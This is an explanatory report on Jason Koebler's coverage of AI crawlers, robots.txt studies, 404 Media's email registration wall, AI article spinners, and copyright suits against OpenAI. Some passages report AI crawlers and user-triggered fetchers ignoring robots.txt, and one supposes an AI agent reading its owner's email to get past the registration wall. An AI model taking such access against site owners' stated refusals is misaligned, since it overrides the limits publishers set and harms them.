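# Jason Koebler on AI scraping, publishers, and 404 Media's defenses against AI crawlers

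## Koebler's reporting on AI crawlers

Jason Koebler is a technology journalist and one of the four owners of 404 Media, a small news site that depends on money from its readers. He reports on how AI companies collect text from the web, and he also argues, in his own name, that AI copies journalists' work and takes their readers. In January 2024, his company began asking for an email address before showing most of its articles, partly to keep out programs that copy text for AI. Koebler is a party to the dispute he covers, so his reporting is worth checking against the studies it draws on. It is mostly accurate, with a couple of minor errors.

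Before 404 Media, Koebler was editor-in-chief of Motherboard, Vice's technology site. He started 404 Media in August 2023 with fellow technology journalists Samantha Cole, Joseph Cox and Emanuel Maiberg, according to a notice in the company's *Behind the Blog*. The Computer History Museum's short profile, *Jason Koebler*, lists his subjects as consumer rights, generative AI, privacy, internet culture and public records.

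### Crawlers, user agents and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and fetches what is on them. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build their indexes. Copying content from pages by program, usually in bulk, is scraping. A crawler normally gives a name when it asks for a page, and this name is its user agent: OpenAI has a crawler that goes by GPTBot, and Anthropic has one that goes by ClaudeBot. Site owners can address crawlers by these names in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site. Two lines are enough to refuse GPTBot:

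```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler. The second bars it from every page, since the slash stands for the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name addresses all crawlers. A crawler that no line covers may fetch any page. The convention dates from 1994, when the concern was badly behaved crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022, but obeying it is still voluntary. The standard lets a site owner specify who may fetch a page, but not for what purpose.

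That gap matters because people use copied articles in at least three ways. An AI company may train a model on the text. A chatbot or search engine may fetch the page to answer someone's question. Or someone may put the article through an article spinner, a tool that rewrites existing articles, and republish it as new. The debate about "AI scraping" often treats these uses as the same thing, though a defense against one may not stop the other two. The two lines above apply only to OpenAI's training crawler, and a spinner needs the text of only one article, which a person can copy by hand. Koebler's best-known articles on crawlers, from July 2024, are mainly about training.

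### The articles of July 2024

In 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*, Koebler reported on *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of academics led by Shayne Longpre of MIT. The researchers took the roughly 4,000 domains that contribute the most text to three public collections of web text that developers use to train models, and added 10,000 domains at random. They then used the Internet Archive's stored copies to track each domain's robots.txt month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

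Koebler wrote that about 5 percent of the 14,000 websites had changed their robots.txt to block AI scrapers, up from about 1 percent in mid-2023, and that 28 percent of the "most actively maintained, critical sources" had done so. Those percentages appear in the study, but they are shares of text rather than of sites, because Longpre and colleagues counted tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Counted by site, the figures were 3.4 percent of the random sample and 26.5 percent of the 2,000 largest domains. Koebler also described the restricted sites as allowing no AI scraping at all, but the study counted a domain if it fully shut out even one of the crawlers on the researchers' list. Of the domains that refused any crawler, 91.5 percent refused OpenAI's and only 52.2 percent refused Meta's. These errors don't affect the article's main point, that restrictions rose steeply. Among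 news sites in the group of largest domains, the restricted share of text went from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent in a year.

Longpre told Koebler that the rise reflected people trying to protect their markets and livelihoods, or in some cases to sell their data. But he worried about academics who build open models for research. They lose access too, because an owner cannot easily use robots.txt to admit a university's crawler while refusing a company's. Koebler added that some data sets made for academic use had ended up in commercial models. Longpre also expected owners to lose patience and refuse every crawler, including those of search engines and web archives.

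The second article, 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024), drew on the same study, in which Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic was actually running. Koebler found that Reuters and the Condé Nast magazines were among them. Owners had been copying blocklists from one another without checking the names. The origin of the two old names was unclear. Anthropic had told the researchers that it did not own them, then told 404 Media that they were crawlers it had once used and since retired. The retirement may have been very recent, since the anonymous operator of Dark Visitors, a website that tracks crawlers, had seen Claude-Web at work as late as July 12, 2024. The operator also said that Apple and Meta had each added a new crawler within the previous month or so, and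 that keeping up by hand was "basically impossible."

The article cites Read the Docs, a service that hosts software documentation, which reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files in May 2024, including 10 terabytes in a single day, and that the bandwidth cost more than $5,000. The article does not identify that crawler as Anthropic's. It also reports that Anthropic's ClaudeBot hit the repair-guide site iFixit nearly a million times in a day. Server logs that Koebler saw for an earlier report, 404 Media's *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit's Website a Million Times in a Day*, showed thousands of requests a minute for several hours.

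Koebler's article about sites blocking the wrong crawlers was updated on July 30 with a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company had configured ClaudeBot to respect existing blocks on the two retired names. If so, the sites in the article were no longer exposed to that crawler, and anyone who cites the piece today should mention the correction. But the update does little to weaken Koebler's complaint, because the site owners were protected by the company's choice to interpret their outdated files generously, which it announced after a reporter had asked.

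### Who does the work of refusing

Both articles support the claim, which Koebler makes most strongly in the second, that the onus of blocking AI scrapers falls "entirely on website owners." Longpre and colleagues write of an "immense burden" on owners, who have to guess in advance every crawler that might come. iFixit's terms of service, for example, already prohibited using its content to train AI. When Koebler asked Anthropic about the traffic, the company sent him a blog post saying that owners who wanted to opt out had to name ClaudeBot in robots.txt. iFixit did so that week. Longpre told Koebler that terms of service can express a nuanced wish but crawlers cannot read them, and that robots.txt, which crawlers can read, is "incredibly coarse."

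The burden can be too much for people with fewer resources than iFixit. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. They also found that four of the eight services that host most artists' websites gave customers no way to change the file. Squarespace offered a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17 percent of the artists there had pressed it, although three quarters of the artists who first learned about robots.txt from the survey said they would probably use the file.

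"Entirely" is too strong, at least now. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Depending on the country, 0.7 to 3.8 percent of sites refused AI training, and the default settings of web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15 to 78 percent of those refusals. Refusals covered 60 to 95 percent of a company's sites when they were the default, but at most 2.1 percent when owners had to turn them on. The burden therefore falls on whoever writes the robots.txt file, which for many small sites is a platform. A news site that manages its own file is closer to the position Koebler describes.

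In his article on the wrong blocks, Koebler wrote that some site owners, tired of trying to keep up, had blocked all crawlers or allowed only a few. He noted that this can cut off search engines, archiving tools and academic research, even when the owners don't intend it, and gave the example of Reddit, which by then allowed only Google. Longpre and colleagues make the same point about Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose stored copies of the web are used to train many AI models but also figure in more than 10,000 research articles. Blocks on the Internet Archive have since become a separate dispute.

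### What has changed since 2024

News sites are much more likely than websites in general to refuse AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, followed 3,369 news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable. In September 2023, 23 percent of them refused at least one AI crawler. Half did by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025, so most of the rise came before Koebler wrote about it. Of the sites that the same service rates as sources of misinformation, about 9 percent refused at least one in 2025.

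The same data can be used to check the ClaudeBot story. In May 2024, 11.1 percent of the reliable sites refused anthropic-ai and 9.9 percent refused Claude-Web, but only 6.5 percent refused ClaudeBot. A year later, between 41 and 44 percent refused each of the three. Publishers had caught up, mostly by adding names to their lists rather than replacing old ones. The retired names are still on many of those lists. In late 2026, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a dashboard run by the news industry standards body IPTC, showed that 37.5 percent of about 500 publishers refused ClaudeBot and 34.2 percent refused anthropic-ai. About half refused no AI crawlers.

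Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that lifted their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Some newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Such publishers seem to use blocks partly as a bargaining position.

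Koebler wrote in 2024 that many companies respect robots.txt and some do not. Two measurements from 2025 identify crawlers in both groups. Liu and colleagues set up two test sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers, then monitored them for six months. Nine crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but crawled the sites anyway. The ninth, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file, though it obeyed when the researchers directed it to the sites. Smaller operators did far worse. Of 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for apps inside ChatGPT, 20 never checked robots.txt.

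Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) analyzed the server logs of 36 university websites in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. On one busy site, they tested three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and compliance fell as the rules tightened. GPTBot and ClaudeBot fully obeyed a total ban, while Bytespider, Applebot and PerplexityBot mostly did not. Applebot had complied well in the other study, and I would not rely heavily on any single crawler's score here, because the controlled test ran on only one site and some of the violations came from other bots using a reputable crawler's name. The two studies agree on GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider.

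Since then the companies have divided their crawlers by purpose, so a site can refuse training use and still appear in a chatbot's answers. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site for online marketing, has set out the companies' stated policies, and they conflict on the crawlers that load a page at the moment a user asks a question:

| Company | Name for training use | Name for search indexing | Name for live fetching | Does robots.txt govern live fetching? |
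|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | It "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | It may not apply |
| Google | Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-Agent | Generally not |

Site owners can name Google-Extended, which is not itself a crawler, in robots.txt to refuse the use of their pages for training while Googlebot continues to collect them for search. OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT-User is that a person triggers the visit, and in December 2025 the company removed its earlier wording about complying with robots.txt. TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing and so has an interest in the result, reported that in the first half of 2026 ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. *Get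 In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

Blocking crawlers by name can fail even when the list is complete and up to date. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler a different set of invented facts, then asked chatbots about the sites to see which crawlers' facts they repeated. Of the 18 chatbots that returned anything usable, ten repeated facts given only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Claude's answers, for example, drew on Brave's. Six chatbots returned facts served to visitors that had identified themselves as ordinary browsers. When the researchers took half the sites offline and closed the other half with robots.txt, 12 chatbots went on returning content from both groups. The crawlers had collected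 that material before the ban, so the test shows how hard it is to withdraw an article, but not how well a ban protects a new one. But where a chatbot gets its text from a search engine, an owner who wants to stay out of its answers may have to leave the search index too, which few news sites could afford.

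## Why 404 Media began asking for an email address

In late January 2024, before Koebler reported on the weaknesses of robots.txt, 404 Media put most of its articles behind a stronger barrier, a registration wall that asks readers for an email address but no money. For the previous five months, almost everything on the site had been free to read without signing up. The founders had considered a paywall on every article at launch but decided against it because they wanted their reporting to reach as many people as possible.

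Koebler explained the change on January 26 in *We Need Your Email Address*, a 404 Media note he wrote under his byline on behalf of all four founders. The founders told readers they wanted to send them articles by email, in the hope that some would eventually pay. They wrote that they had become more aggressive about asking because their own recent journalism had shown them how AI spam was crowding search results and copying their work.

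### The copied articles

In December 2023, the founders noticed that obscure websites were republishing their articles after bots had scraped the text and reworded it with an article spinner. One of the articles was Samantha Cole's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, an investigation of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers use to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Cole had started on it before the company existed, spent nearly a year on it, and consulted a lawyer and many experts. She reported that Stanford researchers had found 3,226 suspected instances in the dataset, and that LAION, the nonprofit behind it, had taken it down. She also found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the risk as early as 2021.

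A site called Nation World News soon ran its own version, under a headline that began "They Delete A Database To Train AI Generative Images." The full headline is so garbled that readers could think the images were supposed to contain abuse material. On a subject this sensitive, a careless rewrite can misinform people as well as draw readers away from the original.

The founders' note mistakenly calls LAION a "large language model," an error Cole's article didn't make. Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, describes LAION-5B as a dataset of images and text captions, though it holds links to the images rather than the images themselves.

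The other three founders had similar experiences. The Clayton County Register, a site full of AI-cloned articles, reworked Koebler's scoop about a Russian stowaway. Emanuel Maiberg's interview with a man about his unfortunate surname appeared on Nation World News and World Nation News. Digital Information World copied Joseph Cox's article about AI plagiarism on Google News. The copy carried the byline of a dental surgeon who published there about every six minutes.

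*Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* (Cox, 2024) helps explain why the founders took the copies seriously. Cox reported on January 18 that AI rewrites of other outlets' stories were appearing in Google News. 404 Media's own articles were missing from topic searches there, so someone who searched for Civitai, an AI company the site had investigated extensively, would find only other people's accounts of it. Google told 404 Media that it ranks news by the quality of the content, not how it was produced, though it treats automatically generated text as spam if the main purpose is to rank well. It also said its systems can take time to pick up a new site.

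According to Gizmodo's *Google Sheds Responsibility for AI Sites Dominating Search Results*, a Google spokesperson later called the claims inaccurate and said the copies had appeared only for "artificially narrow queries." Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, encouraged 404 Media to let Google's crawler past its paywall, which then covered only a small part of the site. Within about a week, 404 Media had put most of the site behind a wall.

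It is hard to say how many readers the copies took, but the only figure from an operator suggests very few. Someone replying for Examiner.com, one of the sites in Cox's article, admitted to 404 Media that the site was using AI to copy other people's work, and complained that more than 400 stories had brought in fewer than 1,000 visits.

### Koebler's test of Byword

Koebler also tried tools that make this kind of copying easy. One of them, SpinRewriter, could turn an article into 1,000 slightly different versions with a click and automatically post them to any number of WordPress sites. He then opened an account with Byword, pasted in the addresses of some 404 Media articles, and instantly got new articles based on them, with AI-generated images. He wrote that the results "were not good, but they were article-shaped."

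Byword ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and customers with larger jobs needed their own key to OpenAI's service. The company was also planning a tool that would work directly from a rival's sitemap, the file that lists a site's page addresses. It already advertised an "SEO heist" (SEO is search engine optimization, or getting pages to rank well on Google) that had used a competitor's sitemap to produce 1,800 articles and, by Byword's account, took 3.6 million in traffic.

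OpenAI supplied the model, but most of the people copying articles ran spam sites and wanted fresh articles they could publish under another name the same day. This threat differs from that of training crawlers such as GPTBot. The founders did not always distinguish between the two when they wrote of "AI" stealing their work, but nearly all the evidence in their note concerns spam sites.

### What a registration wall can stop

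Readers without an account see an article's headline and opening, followed by a prompt to sign up. A free account requires only an email address, according to 404 Media's privacy policy. The site emails a login link instead of using a password, and readers usually stay logged in for weeks or months.

A tool like Byword that follows a link to a walled article should therefore get only the opening. Someone running a spam site can easily get around this by registering with a throwaway address, or by reading the article and pasting it in by hand. The wall probably works because these operations depend on copying many articles with almost no effort, and it is easier to move on to a site without a wall. But the wall doesn't hide headlines, and the "heist" that Byword advertised worked by turning page addresses into titles and generating articles from those titles.

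The part of an article above the sign-up prompt can also contain enough for a short rewrite. In Cole's LAION investigation, that part runs eight paragraphs and includes the researchers' count and the chats among LAION's leaders.

The wall has a clear advantage over robots.txt against training crawlers because it doesn't depend on crawlers following instructions. A crawler without an account gets only the opening paragraphs, whatever name it gives and whether or not the site's owners have heard of it. But the wall doesn't remove what crawlers collected during the five months when the site was open. It also can't stop a chatbot from answering a question using the opening paragraphs or another outlet's summary. Sullivan's suggestion would also have carried a risk that became clearer later, since many chatbots draw on text that search engines have collected.

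In February 2024, Barber and Guaglione found in Digiday's *Media Briefing* column that 404 Media's robots.txt was blocking only GPTBot. Cox told them that OpenAI's was obviously not the only scraper, but that blocking them one at a time was "very much a whack-a-mole solution." He didn't want to ask the site's developer for a change every week, or edit the file himself whenever a new AI tool appeared. His objection was reasonable for a company with four full-time employees, all of them journalists, and Koebler's reporting on outdated blocklists that July supported it.

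### A mailing list of their own

The founders also wanted email addresses for reasons unrelated to the copying of their articles. They wanted to reach readers through a channel "that we own and control" because they no longer trusted social networks or search. Social networks had fragmented, and their algorithms kept changing. All four founders had seen colleagues lose jobs when a publisher built its business around Facebook and Facebook then changed course. They expected AI-written pages to bury their work in search results, and they cited researchers who had studied the decline of search results and warned that AI would make it worse. They wrote that email would let them "bypass Google altogether."

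Money was another reason. Most of 404 Media's income came from paid subscribers, who now pay $10 a month or $100 a year. Automated ads on the site brought in "pennies," and the free newsletter had no sponsor for January or February. The founders reported that in the wall's first week, their mailing list grew and more people quickly became paying subscribers. In a March post about its RSS feed, 404 Media said that a "notable portion" of the new free subscribers had gone on to pay.

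The company gave no numbers in either post, and one week is a short test, especially one that followed a widely noticed story about Google. Roush (2025), in *404 Media founders*, later quoted the founders as saying they have "no real way of knowing exactly where new subscribers come from," and that word of mouth matters most. The wall plausibly helped, since people on a mailing list see more requests to subscribe, but the size of the effect is unknown.

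Some readers objected at once. The founders described them as a small but very vocal group who found the wall gross, manipulative or coercive, and told them they were welcome to feel that way. The founders said that newspapers were failing at a rate of two a week and that nearly all their friends had lost a job in the past few years. They said they were trying to earn enough to keep working without being annoying, and were unwilling to sit by while AI repackaged their articles. This explains why they needed the addresses, but the wall is still a nuisance to someone who followed a link to read one story.

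Email has held up reasonably well as a strategy. In December 2024, in *Declaring platform independence*, Koebler still counted email and RSS among the best ways to reach readers directly. A few months earlier, in its first-anniversary post, 404 Media (2024) had called its business sustainable but named discoverability as its biggest challenge. But a publisher controls only its list of addresses, while other companies run the inboxes. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology for newsrooms, reports in *The AI-driven newsletter apocalypse is coming* (2026) that newsletters' open and click rates are now falling, partly because email providers have begun using AI to sort and filter messages. He expects the slowdown to become a decline. If he is right, algorithms may come between 404 Media and its email readers too.

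### How the defenses have fared

The founders wrote in January 2024 that the wall had stopped AI from scraping and repurposing their articles "for the moment." The wall had been up for only days, and they did not say how they had checked. Two months later, 404 Media reported that it had worked as intended "for the most part."

The wall blocked scrapers, but it also blocked apps that use RSS, a format for collecting new articles from many sites. People who read the site through these apps, including some who paid for it, now saw only the first few lines of each article.

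A single full-text feed would have fixed this, but it would also have given any scraper that found the address a clean copy of every article. The founders knew of another site whose full-text feed had leaked. So they paid two companies, FeedPress and Outpost, to build a system that gives each paying subscriber a feed with its own secret address. If a subscriber posts the address publicly, 404 Media can turn off that feed without affecting anyone else's. Podcasts had long worked this way, but the founders believed they were the first to do it for articles on Ghost, the publishing software they use. Aftermath, another site owned by its journalists, has since adopted the system.

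In July 2025, Koebler wrote in 404 Media's *The Media's Pivot to AI Is Not Real* that the company had tried to block ChatGPT from scraping the site, "though it is clear this is not always working." He did not say what ChatGPT had scraped or how. It may have scraped only the paragraphs open to everyone, so this doesn't prove that the email wall failed.

Other publishers had similar complaints. Digiday reported on a lawsuit in which the publisher Ziff Davis claims that GPTBot's activity rose after Ziff Davis asked OpenAI to stop. The allegation is hard to reconcile with the controlled tests from 2025, in which GPTBot obeyed robots.txt. Skift, a travel news company, said a commercial blocking tool stopped ChatGPT's scraping within a day.

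In 2026, visitors without an account still see a prompt to create a free one partway through articles, including those 404 Media published before it added the prompt. Only paid members can read past the first paragraph or two of *Behind the Blog*, the column in which the staff discuss their own stories. The full-text RSS feed also remains a benefit of paid membership.

The kind of software 404 Media is dealing with has changed. In September, Koebler (2026) wrote about AI agents in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*. These programs can act online for their owners, with access to things like email and bank accounts. One of the pitches the newsroom had received came from an agent that found 404 Media's robots.txt did not block it, then emailed to offer a $399 "audit" of which AI crawlers the site blocks. Another email, supposedly from an agent called Kudzu, objected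 to an article it claimed to have read.

A month later, *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (Koebler, 2026) described dozens of AI-written tips from people with banned Instagram accounts or faulty phone service. ChatGPT had given some of them Koebler's address and written the email for them. Despite the site's defenses, chatbots still have information about 404 Media and what it covers.

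None of these emails shows that an agent got past the registration wall, and the audit offer concerned only robots.txt. But 404 Media introduced the wall when signing up generally required a person with an inbox. An agent that can read its owner's email could request a login link, open it and read the full article, while appearing to the site as a new free subscriber.

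## Koebler's case against AI companies and for human journalism

404 Media put up its registration wall in response to copying, but Koebler also objects that AI companies take journalists' work without consent or payment and send few readers in return. He argues that publishers who build their business around AI are therefore relying on companies that compete with them. He thinks publishers should show readers that people produce their journalism and ask them to pay for it.

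### OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's at a much lower cost. OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. Koebler responded in 404 Media with *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data*, which includes a long line of typed laughter.

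Training one model on another's output is called distillation. A developer sends an existing model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a new model to answer similarly. The new model can pick up much of the older one's ability without the cost of developing that ability from scratch. David Sacks, the White House's new AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this.

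Koebler found the complaint absurd because OpenAI had gathered its own training data largely without authorization, sometimes in violation of websites' terms of service. He noted that when AI companies are sued over this, they argue that they are allowed to take the data and don't deny taking it.

OpenAI could reply that the cases are legally different. Its terms of service restrict what customers may do with its models' output, so its complaint against DeepSeek is partly about a contract, while its dispute with publishers is mostly about copyright. But websites have terms too, and Anthropic crawled iFixit even though the site's terms already prohibited AI training. A better reply is that DeepSeek copied a product to build a direct rival, whereas OpenAI turns articles into something new. News publishers say ChatGPT is their rival too, and whether it is one is among the questions now before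 the courts.

Someone could also accept everything Koebler says about OpenAI's hypocrisy and still conclude that both companies should be free to copy. Koebler himself isn't a strict defender of copyright. In *Come and Take It*, Koebler (2026) praised people who use AI to reverse engineer devices they own, for example to remove surveillance ads from smart TVs, and criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for blocking some of them. He wrote that big tech accepts AI-powered copyright circumvention when a massive company scrapes the internet, but not when customers use the resulting tools on their own gadgets. This example is weaker than the DeepSeek one, because an OpenAI engineer said that the blocks were mostly accidental and that the company doesn't prohibit reverse engineering. But it suggests that Koebler objects less to copying itself than to large companies taking from people with less power.

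Consent can also be a formality. In *Objection, your honor*, Koebler (2026) described new commercial terms that let Meta use content from websites linked to its business accounts. After a backlash, Meta delayed the terms by three weeks, removed the word "train," and limited the use to "advertising and business products." Koebler thought the revised terms still gave Meta plenty of leeway. Users in the UK and EU could object by filling out a form, but only if they knew about the change, which he said Meta had "buried."

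### Whether training is fair use

OpenAI openly says that it trained its models on web pages that included news articles. In *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its September brief in the lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, the company argues that this is fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some copying without a license. To decide whether copying is fair use, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

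OpenAI argues that training serves a different purpose from journalism, because a model learns language patterns and facts to write new text. It also argues that news is mostly factual and that nobody owns facts. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found only 24 cases in which the chatbot repeated the publishers' articles word for word.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers count 10.8 million articles taken. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's number, because the publishers are counting what went into the system and OpenAI is counting what came out verbatim. Koebler worries most about a machine that "duplicates the work you've already created," which neither number measures because ChatGPT can do that in different words. Copyright may not help him there, since according to OpenAI, the court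 has already rejected the claim that the company's models infringe by summarizing the facts in articles.

US courts have so far ruled differently in different kinds of cases. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training AI models on books was fair use. The *Bartz* ruling did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that its case is different because the California plaintiffs didn't show that AI output competed with their work.

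On September 29, 2026, copyright owners won the first US appeals court ruling on AI training. The legal research company Ross Intelligence had used summaries of court opinions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing search engine, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defense. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case."

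Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the ruling as a warning to companies like OpenAI. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The ruling helps publishers only a little, because it doesn't bind the New York court, Ross's system didn't generate text, and Ross competed with Westlaw far more directly than ChatGPT competes with a newspaper.

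The US government supports OpenAI in the Times case, arguing that limiting the development of language models through a misunderstanding of fair use would hinder creative and scientific progress (United States, 2026). The news organizations told Judge Sidney Stein that the tech companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Stein had not ruled as of early November.

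The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If Stein agrees, publishers will lose on training, the subject of Koebler's best-known articles on crawlers, but win on reproducing pages in answers, which competes more directly for readers.

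OpenAI also argues that publishers gave implied permission for ChatGPT to fetch their pages if they knew about its crawler and didn't block it, and that the Times waited nearly a year before blocking it. This is a fair point against a large company with lawyers and engineers, but a much weaker one against the owner of a small site. Koebler's reporting on outdated blocklists showed that even owners who tried to block AI crawlers could fail. OpenAI's brief also says publishers can opt out through robots.txt, but the company now says robots.txt "may not apply" when ChatGPT fetches a page for a user.

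### How many readers AI sends back

In July 2025, Koebler wrote in 404 Media that the site had gained only one paying subscriber through a link from ChatGPT, on May 23. By his count, ChatGPT had sent the site about 1,600 pageviews in nearly two years, slightly fewer than a Czech news aggregator. Google had sent roughly 3 million visitors.

Koebler calculated that Google's figure was 187,400 percent higher, but he was comparing visitors from Google with pageviews from ChatGPT. One visitor can open several pages, so the 1,600 pageviews probably came from fewer than 1,600 visitors, and the real gap is probably larger. He also didn't say how many of Google's visitors subscribed, so one subscriber from ChatGPT isn't enough to show whether people who come from there are less willing to pay.

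The comparison is also less fair to ChatGPT because 404 Media was trying to block it, as Koebler says, and because OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Search until October 2024, more than halfway through the period. His numbers show that ChatGPT sent 404 Media almost no readers, but not how many it could send to a site that didn't try to block it.

When discussing sites that don't block ChatGPT, Koebler cited a finding by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that OpenAI crawled 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website. Google's ratio at about that time was 18 to one. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it benefits when site owners worry about them. Its ratio also counts pages collected for training, which don't bring sites readers, and leaves out some visits from apps that don't report where visitors came from. Still, the gap is so large that OpenAI probably did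 send far fewer visitors per page crawled than Google.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist OpenAI hired for the Times case, studied individual users' data and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' websites. His finding is compatible with Koebler's numbers, because ChatGPT may send publishers very few readers without having taken many away. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized Goldfarb's analysis but offered no empirical analysis of their own. However, Goldfarb was working for one side, and most of the sites he studied belong to much larger companies than 404 Media.

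The evidence of lost readers is stronger for Google. Koebler wrote that Google traffic had "begun to dry up" because of AI-generated spam and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. He didn't say how much 404 Media's own Google traffic had changed. Digital Content Next, a trade group for large publishers, surveyed 19 of its members and found that the median company's traffic from Google search was 10 percent lower in May and June 2025 than a year earlier. News brands lost 7 percent and other brands 14 percent.

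Later figures are worse. In January 2026, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published data from the analytics company Chartbeat on more than 2,500 news sites. Google search traffic to those sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States. The comparison starts in the month of a US presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, so some of the American decline would probably have happened anyway.

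Neither set of figures shows how much of the decline AI Overviews caused. The Pew Research Center came closer by tracking the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of searches that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of the searches with a summary. But Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people may be less likely to click after asking a question that has a short answer, whether or not they see a summary.

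Google disputes that its summaries are reducing traffic to websites. In August 2025, Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, though she didn't publish the numbers. She also wrote that people were increasingly choosing forums, videos and podcasts. If so, Google could be sending the web as many visitors as before while sending fewer to news sites.

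Koebler is therefore right that news sites were losing Google traffic, and AI Overviews are probably part of the reason. But these data don't fully support his claim that Google's summaries and AI spam have "obliterated" the business models of many media websites. Losing 7 percent of traffic is painful but survivable, while losing a third could ruin a site that depends on advertising.

### Licensing deals and "AI-first" newsrooms

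Koebler accepts that partnering with an AI company is "a business move," but he objects to depending on the money because it comes from companies whose products could replace the publisher's own. He also thinks "AI-first" is a buzzword that lets executives sound forward-looking to investors, often while they lay off staff.

One of his examples is Business Insider, which laid off 21 percent of its workforce in May 2025. In the letter announcing the cuts, its chief executive, Barbara Peng, wrote that the company was "going all-in on AI." She said that more than 70 percent of employees already used ChatGPT regularly and that the goal was 100 percent. Koebler argues convincingly that this is a poor measure of success, since the number of employees using a tool doesn't show whether readers will pay for what they produce. But the letter doesn't prove that AI caused the layoffs or that the strategy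 will fail.

His other example, Hearst Newspapers, is less damning. In a recording of a 2024 staff meeting that 404 Media obtained, executives described using AI for slide decks, reader quizzes, translations and email summaries. They also described Assembly, which transcribes videos of public meetings and alerts reporters to what happened. A quiz generator probably won't save a newspaper, but Assembly could help reporters find stories in meetings they had no time to attend. *The New York Times* also uses models from OpenAI, which it is suing. Koebler's argument is stronger against publishers relying on AI as a business plan than against those using it as a tool.

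Both of his examples also have ties to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists Hearst among its partners, along with Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider. Axel Springer signed its deal in 2023, but Business Insider still laid off staff less than two years later.

The best argument for licensing deals is that publishers may otherwise get no money from AI companies. These companies have already copied much of the text, and if courts decide that training is fair use, publishers will have little left to sell for that purpose. A publisher that signs before the ruling gets paid while AI companies are still unsure whether they need a license. Deals can also support reporting. Axios says its agreement with OpenAI mostly focuses on expanding its local coverage.

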